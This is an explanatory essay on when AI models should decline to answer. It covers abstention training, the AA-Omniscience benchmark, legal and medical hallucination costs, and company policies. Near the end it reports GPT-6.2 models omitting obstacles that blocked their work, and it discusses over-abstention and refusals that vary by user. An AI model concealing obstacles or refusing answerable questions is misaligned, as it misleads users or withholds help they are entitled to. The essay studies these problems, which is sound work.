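A model's explanation for not answering should be checked because it can itself be a hallucination. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked models how much protection copper horse armor gives in the game Minecraft, using documents that predate the item. Qwen3-32B replied that it "is not a recognized item in the game" and would give 0 points, but the correct figure is 4. The model had grounds to say only that its documents did not mention the item.

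### Gains that stay with the training questions

A model that learns when to decline one kind of question may judge poorly when to decline another. The clearest cases come from training on "I don't know" labels. A model that Wei and colleagues trained this way on CRAG's factual questions declined 91% of a set of school mathematics problems and solved 2%, compared with 83% solved without this training. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the same kind of training cut a Llama model's correct answers on a multiple-choice set from 82% to 10%, and the model declined 88% of the questions. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier work that also concluded that abstention learned through this kind of supervised training transfers poorly to new domains and models.

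Reinforcement learning has generalized better so far. Wei and colleagues' three-valued model solved 85% of the same mathematics problems and declined only 3%. Abstain-R1 still answered most of the unanswerable questions in Abstain-QA, a set it had not trained on, but it declined 40% of them, compared with 30% for its starting model and 9% for DeepSeek-R1.

Stated confidence also gets less reliable on new material. The Brier-trained model's calibration error was seven times as high on the six other sets as on HotpotQA, and on those sets it tended to be overconfident. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to one question and added up the confidence given to each distinct answer, the total stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA. On the unfamiliar sets it often exceeded 100%, even though at most one of the answers could be right.

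## What tests of abstention show

Most of the models in these training experiments have 3 to 8 billion parameters. Judging how well the leading commercial models abstain takes a test that counts wrong answers separately from abstentions, and that someone keeps running as new models come out. AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, does both. (SimpleQA also records abstentions, but developers often quote only its accuracy figure, and HalluHard grades long answers with citations.)

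### How AA-Omniscience scores a model

The original *AA-Omniscience* benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, an agent built on a language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. Models answer without web search or other tools.

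The main score, the AA-Omniscience Index, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It runs from −100 to 100 and is the same as the average score at an error penalty of L = 1, multiplied by 100. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate" with an unusual denominator:

AA hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

Right answers are left out. Here are three invented models, each with 100 questions and no partly right answers:

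| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 57 | 40 | 0 |
| Wrong | 37 | 10 | 0 |
| Declined | 6 | 50 | 100 |
| Index | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Error rate | 37% | 10% | 0% |
| AA hallucination rate | 37/43 = 86% | 10/60 = 17% | 0/100 = 0% |

Model A's 86% means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 86% of the time instead of declining. The share of its answers that were wrong was lower, at 39% (37 of 94).

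Model C declines every question and gets a perfect hallucination rate. Something close to this happened on the leaderboard in early September 2026, when MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. The next lowest was 12%. The index is harder to game this way, because a model that never answers scores 0.

The rate can also get worse when a model improves. Suppose Model A learns the answers to the six questions it used to decline and changes in no other way. It now gets 63 right and 37 wrong, so its index rises from 20 to 26, but its AA hallucination rate rises from 86% to 100%. The error rates below are therefore calculated by multiplying the AA hallucination rate by the share of questions the model did not get right. They are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

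### Ten months of scores

When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* (2025) on 16 November 2025, only three models scored above zero: Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. The others gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest AA hallucination rate, which the announcement gives as both 28% and 26%. Grok 4 had the highest accuracy. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

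Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon became the fourth model to score above zero, with 13 points, as The Decoder reported in *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. It led mainly because its accuracy was 14 points higher than Grok 4's. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis still listed different companies' models as having the highest accuracy (GPT-5.5, at 57%) and the lowest AA hallucination rate (Grok 4.20, at 17%). By August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the index with 43 points, and in early September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44.

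Most of that rise reflects greater knowledge rather than better judgement about when to decline. Claude 4.1 Opus had an index of 4.8 and an AA hallucination rate of 48%, which together imply about 36% right answers and 31% wrong ones. Claude Fable 5 had 65% right and 22% wrong. So about 30 of the 39 points gained came from more right answers and about 9 from fewer wrong ones. Of the questions it failed to get right, Fable 5 gave wrong answers to 64%, compared with 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus. Artificial Analysis likewise attributed Fable 5's score to leading accuracy "rather than low hallucinations".

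The next version, Claude Fable 5.1, continued in this direction. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured its accuracy at 67.2%, up from 65.4%, and its AA hallucination rate at 72.6%, up from 63.6%. As shares of all questions, right and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 percentage points, which leaves the index unchanged. With a penalty of three points per error, the new version would score lower than the old one. It declined to answer only 6.6% of the questions.

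Two models with nearly the same index can behave very differently. On 30 September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) compared Google's new model with GPT-6 Astra at its maximum reasoning setting. The last two rows are calculated from the others:

| | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Index (L = 1) | 42 | 43 |
| Right answers | 50% | 63% |
| AA hallucination rate | 15% | 51% |
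| *Error rate* | 8% | 19% |
| *Score at L = 3, on the same scale* | 28 | 6 |

A quiz player who loses nothing by guessing should prefer GPT-6 Astra, while someone for whom an error does three times as much harm as a right answer does good should clearly prefer Argon. The index fixes the penalty for an error at 1, so it can't determine which model is better for a given user.

### Version 1.1

In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set. It removed questions that had become too easy or that it had published, added others, and revised some that were ambiguous or wrong. Artificial Analysis (2026) says models score about 2 points lower on average on the new set. The set now has 3,000 questions, according to the methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and the index is now called the net score.

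The figures below combine Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page with its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Each model ran at its highest reasoning setting, and figures in italics are calculated from the published ones:

| | Net score | Right answers | AA hallucination rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 58% | 11% | *5%* |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | *65%* | 50% | *17%* |
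| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | *69%* | *22%* |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 46 | *48%* | 4% | *2%* |

Fable 5.1 and Argon tie, although Fable 5.1 makes about ten times as many errors. Carbon gets 10 points more right than Argon and about 2.5 points more wrong, so it does better unless an error costs more than about four times what a right answer earns. (Google has since released Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) puts one point above Carbon on its general Intelligence Index.)

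The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models still lead on knowledge. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on version 1.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra the second highest. GPT-6.2 Astra has an AA hallucination rate of 59%, compared with 50% for GPT-6 Astra and 55% for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol.

The rise from 50% to 59% may not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra gives more false answers than GPT-6 Astra. If it is at least as accurate as Fable 5.1, which scored 68%, its error rate is no more than about 19%. GPT-6 Astra's error rate on the original questions was about the same. OpenAI's newer model probably knows more than its predecessor but is no better at declining to answer when it doesn't know. Google's models are much better at declining but give fewer right answers.

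Artificial Analysis also uses the benchmark in its Intelligence Index, where accuracy counts for 10% of the total and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the AA hallucination rate) for 5%. The awkward denominator therefore affects a ranking that developers compete on. A model that declines every question would get the full 5 points for non-hallucination. Fable 5.1 would gain nothing by learning more of the facts it now declines to give. Correctly answering one more of these questions per 100 asked would add 0.10 points for accuracy, but it would also raise the model's AA hallucination rate from about 69% to 71%, which would subtract 0.11 points. Using the net score in the ranking would avoid both problems.

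### Questions that have no answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience is meant to have a right answer, so the benchmark tests only whether a model declines when it lacks the knowledge. AbstentionBench, which researchers at Meta published in 2025, concentrates on defective questions. It combines 20 datasets, whose unanswerable questions fall into several kinds. The examples here are invented:

- The answer is unknown: "How many people will live in Oslo in 2090?"
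- Information is missing: "A train leaves at three o'clock. When does it arrive?"
- The premise is false: "Why did Norway leave the European Union?" (It never joined.)
- The answer is a matter of opinion: "Was Bach a better composer than Mozart?"
- The model's information may be out of date: "Who won the most recent election?"

The main finding was that training models to reason lowered abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which this training focuses on. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. A carefully written instruction improved abstention but did not solve the problem.

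It is unclear whether newer models repeat this pattern. Reinforcement learning lowered abstention in the small models that Song and colleagues trained, but OLMo 3 abstained slightly more after it. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra both reason at length, but Argon's AA hallucination rate is 4% and Astra's is 59%. Reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily make a model guess, at least when it lacks a fact. AA-Omniscience does not test whether a model notices a false premise or a missing departure time, so Argon's low rate doesn't show that it would.

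### When agents should not act

An agent can do harm by acting when it should have stopped, even if it makes no false statement. AgentAbstain, a benchmark from July 2026, uses matched pairs of tasks to test whether agents abstain when they should. Suppose an agent is asked to book Mrs Hale's blood test. In one version, the clinic's records contain one Mrs Hale, and the agent should make the booking. In the other, they contain two, with no way to tell which is meant, and the agent should ask. An agent that always books or never books gets half of such tasks right, so only one that notices the difference can handle both versions. Tests made up entirely of unanswerable questions lack this control, as several earlier results showed.

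Agents can also fail to disclose problems they met during a task. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests. In two of the tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduce these omissions.

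The report may contain no false sentence, so such an omission is not quite a hallucination, but it does leave the user with a false belief, which is enough for Reiter's definition. It is also a failure to abstain, because the honest reply would have been that the agent could not finish that part of the task. A benchmark that counts right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know" would miss the omission unless its graders knew what problem the agent had run into.

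Artificial Analysis found a related change in GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on a set of questions about software code because it left out key facts more often. Leaving out facts is different from concealing obstacles, so the two findings may have different causes.

### What the scores leave uncertain

A model's AA-Omniscience score may depend considerably on the question set. Argon's AA hallucination rate was 15% on the original set in September and 4% on version 1.1 a month later, while its accuracy went from 50% to 48%. Its error rate therefore fell from about 8% to 2%, possibly because many of the answers marked wrong in September were reasonable replies to ambiguous or mistaken questions. But GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate barely moved, from 51% to 50%, so flawed questions can't be the whole explanation unless they affected the two models very differently.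 Google might also have changed Argon between the tests.

Grading errors matter most for the most cautious models. An error rate of 2% on 3,000 questions is only about 60 wrong answers. If a grader mistakenly rejected one in 50 of Argon's right answers, that alone would account for nearly half of those 60. Deciding what counts as an abstention is also difficult, as Moon's study of open rubrics showed. In a separate test of legal work, Artificial Analysis now uses three judges instead of one and gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

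Chance also affects the scores, since each model answers each question only once. With 3,000 questions, a net score of about 50 has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points either way. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 are 2 points apart, so their order could change with another set of similar questions.

Benchmarks also differ from everyday chatbot use. Many chatbots can search the web, but AA-Omniscience doesn't allow this. It is therefore a good test of a model's unaided knowledge but a poor guide to how often a chatbot with search gives false answers. Its questions come from professional and academic sources, and few users would ask them in that form. A 2026 benchmark from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact instead tests chatbots' answers to public questions.

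Some scores include answers from more than one model. When Anthropic's safety system flags a request, the service passes it to an older model, and Claude Opus 4.8 handled 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions put to Claude Fable 5. Users may get the same substitution, so the score can still be a fair measure of the product, but it is a less exact measure of what Fable 5 knows or when it declines.

The SimpleQA and search experiments showed that abstention also depends on the prompt and on earlier turns of the conversation. A model may therefore abstain far less often than the leaderboard suggests when a user writes "just give me your best guess" or has already received ten good answers in the conversation.

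## Abstention as a safeguard in high-stakes use, and its costs

A leaderboard can show that one model declines more often than another, but it can't show whether a hospital or a law firm should want that. The answer depends on what happens after the model declines. The case for abstention as a safeguard rests on four premises:

1. A wrong answer costs more than no answer.
2. The user cannot cheaply spot the error.
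3. The system has a usable signal that it is about to be wrong.
4. A person or another source can take over when the system declines.

Abstention is useful as a safeguard when wrong answers do more harm than no answer and users can't easily recognize errors and discard the bad answers themselves. The model also needs a usable signal of when it is likely to be wrong, or it will decline at random. Someone else must be able to take over when it declines, or the user will go without help. Most of the evidence comes from law and medicine, and it supports some of these conditions better than others.

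### What a wrong answer costs

In 2023 a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving such material (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The count comes from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, which listed 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). With a few exceptions, the database includes only decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*), so it misses errors that nobody noticed.

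The number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and doesn't consider hallucinated filings a major problem. But Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations*, found over 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, a number that was growing each year. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain*, cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently decline. Lawyers may also be checking more carefully, which would lower the count even if the models had not improved.

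After a bad filing, someone else has to check the citations, and the court may have to hold a hearing and decide on sanctions. If a research tool declines to answer, the lawyer only has to look something up. Demir therefore weights a wrong citation k times as heavily as a needless review. It seems safe to assume that k is greater than 1, but Demir knows of no empirical estimate for legal research and uses illustrative values of 1, 5 and 10.

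In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from consultation notes written by a language model. About 1.5% of the sentences contained a hallucination. The clinicians judged 44% of these hallucinations to be major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The notes also left out information, but only 17% of the omissions were major. A false statement was more likely to be dangerous than a missing one, although an omission doesn't alert the doctor that information is missing, as an explicit "I couldn't tell" would.

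For some questions, declining to answer can be as harmful as answering wrongly. If someone with chest pain asks whether to call an ambulance, a bare "I don't know" could delay help as much as a mistaken "no". The model should recommend calling one, which it can do without knowing the diagnosis.

### Whether users can spot the error

Google defended its AI Overviews, the summaries shown with its search results, in a German case partly by arguing that users could check them. On 28 May 2026 LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, granted two related publishing companies an interim injunction. In January, a search for one company's name and the German word for "scam" had produced an overview that began with "Yes". It linked the publishers to other companies and accused them of subscription traps, of billing people after phone calls that never took place, and of changing names to avoid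 identification. None of the linked pages connected the publishers to those companies. The page cited as the source, a law firm's article, didn't mention the publishers.

Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI output blindly. The court answered that liability for a statement does not normally disappear because users could disprove it through further research. The overview was understandable on its own and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so users generally had no reason to check it. The court also said the feature would be much less useful if people had to verify every link. That argument applies outside German law too, since checking uses up the time a summary is meant to save.

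The injunction forbids specific false claims and doesn't require Google's system to abstain. The court thought Google could compare its overviews with the pages they were based on, and a system that did so could leave out anything those pages didn't support. Google was set to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). It also publicly repeated that "people can dig deeper and verify" (The Decoder, 2026, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI overviews are Google's own words*).

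Lawyers have more training in checking sources than most people who use a search engine, but some errors are hard for them to catch too. Anyone with access to court records can find out that a case doesn't exist. Checking whether a real case supports the point it is cited for takes longer. In a public tracker that Demir consulted, 933 of 2,203 court matters involved real cases that didn't support the point. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice* (2025) gave the example of asking a research tool whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense. The tool might give a plausible answer with a citation, but the defender would have to read the case to discover that it didn't support the answer.

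Automatic checking helps, but it can take many steps and raise many false alarms. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and had five models look for them. GPT-5, using tools as an agent, found 84.4% of the errors but took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were justified, was 55.0%. If both figures cover the same excerpts, only about 41% of its warnings were justified. The researchers add that people without subscriptions to commercial legal databases are at a disadvantage.

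Commercial legal research tools make too many errors for occasional checks to be enough. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 journal article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in tools that retrieve legal documents before answering. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested tools from the two main vendors on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance laws. Westlaw AI was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. Westlaw's tool tended to report laws that didn't exist, with 596 false positives, while the Lexis tool found only 29% of the provisions that did exist.

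The Lexis errors also show why abstention has to be explicit. For one question, the tool listed the states that have a particular provision but left out Alabama, which has it. A reader would take the omission to mean that Alabama has no such law, even if the tool had only failed to find the statute. An abstaining tool would have listed Alabama as undetermined.

These studies measure different tasks, so their error rates are not directly comparable, as *From Process to Evidence* (2026) warns. Specialists in fields other than law also miss errors. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 references to works that don't exist. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

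Patients are in an even weaker position. In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study by Shekar and colleagues, 300 people without medical training rated answers to health questions. Some answers came from doctors and some from a language model, and physicians had sorted the model's answers by accuracy. On average, participants rated the low-accuracy answers about as trustworthy as the doctors'. They evidently couldn't judge the quality of the answers well enough to decide which ones to check.

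### Whether the system has a usable signal

Demir tested whether models detect when the right legal authority is missing. The test used 5,314 passages from CaseHOLD, a dataset of excerpts from US court opinions that each cite a case. The model must pick the cited case's holding (the point of law that the case decided) from five options. Demir added the option "none of these" and, in 1,670 items, replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

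Six ordinary language models, mostly smaller and cheaper ones, still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the items that had no correct one. Demir also tested four "decision models", which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of these, TypeSafe's Jev, picked a holding in 30% of the items that had no correct one. But it also chose "none of these" in 26.2% of the items that did have a correct holding, while each of the ordinary models did so in fewer than 8%.

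By a rough calculation from the published rates, Jev made about 129 fewer wrong picks on the altered items than Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most cautious ordinary model, but at least 663 more needless abstentions on the others. Jev's caution would be worth it only if a wrong citation did more harm than about five needless lookups. That threshold may be lower, because some of Jev's needless abstentions probably replaced wrong picks. Demir made better use of the signal by accepting the best ordinary model's answer only when a decision model agreed, which halved the wrong citations.

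In medicine, Griot and colleagues gave 12 models an explicit way to decline. Their test, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, added "I don't know or cannot answer" and "None of the above" to the options in medical exam questions, and included some questions that nobody could answer. The models did well on ordinary questions but kept giving confident answers when no right option was available. (They date from 2024 or earlier.)

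In a *Communications Medicine* paper the same year, Omar and colleagues tested a different kind of defect. They wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test that doesn't exist. Six models accepted or elaborated on the false detail in 66% of replies on average. Telling the models to use only validated clinical information and acknowledge uncertainty lowered this to 44%, and to 23% for GPT-4o, the best of the six. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference. So the models could recognize some false details that they accepted under the ordinary prompt, but they still made many errors with the added instruction.

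An agent also needs the signal before it acts. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, the benchmark of matched tasks (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, acted and abstained correctly in 59.5% of 263 pairs, and 13 of the 17 did so in fewer than half. Some agents declined too late. For example, an agent asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one might cancel first and then find a problem with the new booking. It would honestly report that it couldn't complete the task, but the traveler would have no flight.

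### Whether anyone can take over

When a research tool declines to answer, a lawyer can consult a law report, but people representing themselves have fewer alternatives. According to Hicks, they account for most of the cases in Charlotin's database and often turn to AI because they can't get a lawyer. They are also more likely than lawyers to ask questions based on a misunderstanding of the law. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that a model that doesn't abstain when the facts are sparse may accept the user's mistaken premise and build its answer on it. People representing themselves therefore have the most to gain from abstention, even though they have the fewest other sources of help.

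How much users lose when a model abstains depends on how good their alternatives are. Bean and colleagues studied this for health questions in a randomized trial with 1,298 people in the UK, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Participants read descriptions of medical problems and decided what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. On their own, the chatbots identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used them did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than the control group.

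In this trial, then, people would have lost little if the chatbots had declined every question. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may get more useful information out of the conversation. The result also doesn't extend to people without access to a search engine or doctor.

Human sources make mistakes too. Afane and colleagues used a compilation by attorneys at the US Department of Labor as their answer key. When their own research tool, STARA, seemed to be wrong, they checked the statutes and found that the attorneys had often missed a provision. Correcting for these omissions raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. They didn't make the same corrections for the commercial tools, whose scores might also have risen. Referring a question to an expert therefore usually lowers the error rate but doesn't eliminate it.

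### A worked example of the cost

Suppose that a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. Its developer adds a check that makes it decline 150 of them, of which 70 would have been wrong and 80 right. The system now gives 850 answers, of which 30 are wrong, so the share of wrong answers falls from 10% to 3.5%. In exchange, users lose 80 right answers. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs L, the exchange pays when

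70 × L > 80, or L > 1.14

An error therefore has to cost more than about 1.14 lost right answers. This agrees with Chow's rule, since 53% of the declined answers would have been right and an L of 1.14 gives a threshold of 53%. With a less accurate check, the price is higher:

| 150 answers declined by | Wrong answers removed | Right answers lost | Wrong answers remaining | Pays if L is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
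| The check in the example | 70 | 80 | 30 of 850 (3.5%) | 1.14 |
| A weaker check | 40 | 110 | 60 of 850 (7.1%) | 2.75 |
| Random choice | 15 | 135 | 85 of 850 (10%) | 9 |

As the model improves, the check also stops more right answers for each wrong one it catches. Suppose a better model gets only 20 of the 1,000 questions wrong, and the check still catches 70% of wrong answers and stops about 9% of right ones. It now removes 14 wrong answers and 87 right ones, so L has to be above about 6.2 for the check to be worthwhile. A check that made sense for an earlier model may therefore not be worth keeping after the model improves, unless the check improves too or errors are very harmful.

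So far the example assumes that a declined question earns nothing. If a person correctly answers all 150 declined questions, users regain the 80 right answers lost to abstention and gain 70 more. Let c be the cost of each review, in units of one right answer. The total gain over having the model answer every question is then 70 × L + 70 − 150 × c, which is positive when c is less than 0.47 × (1 + L). At L = 1, a review may cost up to 0.93, nearly the value of a right answer. At L = 9, it may cost up to 4.7. Hospitals and law firms already employ people who could do these reviews, which makes abstention more attractive there than in a chatbot that someone uses alone at home.

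### How expressed doubt changes reliance

A system could also give all 150 doubtful answers with a warning, which would keep the 80 right ones. Whether this helps depends on how users respond to the warning. Kim, Liao and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 404 people who answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Their accuracy seems to have improved because they followed fewer of the engine's wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

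A warning that appears equally often on right and wrong answers would lower reliance on both. Steyvers and colleagues tested a more informative kind of warning in a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. People who read a model's ordinary explanations overestimated its accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at judging the model's accuracy and telling right answers from wrong ones.

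Xu, Song and Lee reported in 2025 that a medium level of stated uncertainty led to higher trust, satisfaction and task performance than either a high or a low level. In a later experiment with 308 participants, Kim, Liao and others found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the reply gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

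These experiments lasted a single session, and the participants had no patient or client to protect. Someone who sees "I'm not sure" on every tenth answer for a year may learn to ignore it or learn how often it is justified. The results are good evidence that wording changes reliance in the short term, but they don't show how hospital staff would respond over time.

### Objections to abstention

Over-abstention withholds help that the system could have given. Jev abstained needlessly on more than a quarter of the answerable legal items, which would probably drive many lawyers away. A system can limit the loss by declining only the doubtful part of a reply. For example, it can state that a statute applies but decline to say how courts have interpreted it. It can also give the doubtful answer, marked as doubtful, to a user who can check it. Neither remedy works unless the system can identify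 which part is doubtful.

Users may also prefer confident answers, so a provider whose model declines more often could lose customers. The raters described earlier were biased against expressed doubt, and Kim, Liao and colleagues found that expressed doubt lowered participants' confidence in the system. But those participants also answered more accurately, so people may prefer answers that help them less. A firm that buys a tool for its staff can test how accurate their work becomes instead of asking whether they like it. Consumer chatbots are less likely to be chosen for accuracy, because the user picks the product and may never find out which answers were wrong.

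Abstention may affect languages and groups of users unevenly. Feng and colleagues reported in 2024 that abstention methods developed for English performed up to 20.5% worse in languages with little training data. In those languages, a model might decline more often or fail to decline when it should. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara found differences between users of the same language. Claude 3 Opus refused about 11% of questions when the prompt described the user as a less educated, non-native English speaker, compared with 3.6% when the prompt gave no description. Some of those may have been safety refusals, which also leave the user without an answer.

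Developers can respond by measuring errors and over-abstention separately for each group. The group-specific cut-offs described earlier keep error rates within the target, but the model then answers less often for a group where its estimates are poor. Achieving both equal error rates and equal access to answers may require better training data for that group.

The check misses errors that the model makes confidently. In the worked example, 30 wrong answers remain, and many would probably be errors that the model repeats every time. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that a system that seems more accurate can encourage uncritical reliance. Abstention might do the same, because a user who has seen the system decline may assume that it is sure of everything else. In the example, if users had been catching more than 70 of the 100 original errors and then stopped checking, abstention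 would let more errors through. Most users seem unlikely to catch that many, given how poorly people spotted errors in the studies above. Specialists who check every citation might, and they should keep doing so. Comparing the answer with its sources, or with a second model, can catch some errors that a check based on the model's own confidence misses.

Finally, providers may withhold answers to avoid liability. After the Munich ruling, Google's safest course might be to show no overview for any search that combines a company's name with "scam", including searches by people who are being cheated. Google told the court that liability could make AI in search impossible, but the judges found that it had neither explained nor substantiated this. A warning may be a less drastic response. In the publishers' case, later overviews explicitly told readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious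 company, which was more useful than showing nothing.

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, defend liability by arguing that a company would be responsible for the same mistakes if it had hired people to write the summaries. That is a good reason to hold providers responsible for false statements, but they still have an incentive to decline too often, because a publisher defamed by an overview can sue, while a user who got no answer usually has no claim. In the United States, much of the pressure falls on lawyers instead. Demir notes that the State Bar of California has proposed making them verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Such a rule gives the provider of the research tool less reason to decline, even though lawyers who use it have more reason to want a tool that declines when it should.

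### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of an unsure model

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. The first version, from May 2024, ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Later versions add that a model should generally express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does, and that it should be more cautious when an error could cause serious harm.

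The ranking supports the premise that a wrong answer is worse than no answer, but it gives no numbers, so it can't settle close cases. Suppose a model is 60% sure of a drug's maximum dose. A hedged answer has a 60% chance of being better than silence and a 40% chance of being worse. The right choice depends on how much better or worse the answer would be, which the model has to judge from context.

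Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, treats uncertainty mainly as a matter of honesty. Claude should be calibrated, admit when it lacks knowledge, and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has, which also rules out hedging an answer it is sure of. Claude may decline to answer, but it should do so openly instead of being deliberately vague. The constitution also says that excessive caution, such as adding needless caveats, has real downsides.

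The Model Spec and the constitution would often lead to the same reply, but a model following the Model Spec first considers how a warning would affect the user's decision, while one following the constitution first considers whether the reply conveys its actual confidence. If a user wants trivia for a party and the model is 80% sure, the Model Spec's rule of thumb might allow it to answer without a warning because little depends on the answer. The constitution's standard would favor some sign of doubt even then.

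Under the constitution, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look for help elsewhere, and refer them to emergency services when a life is at risk. Businesses can't override either default with their instructions. A self-represented litigant whose question Claude declined would at least know that it needs another source.

Neither document guarantees that a model behaves this way. On the AA-Omniscience questions they did not answer correctly, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra both gave a wrong answer more often than they declined to answer.
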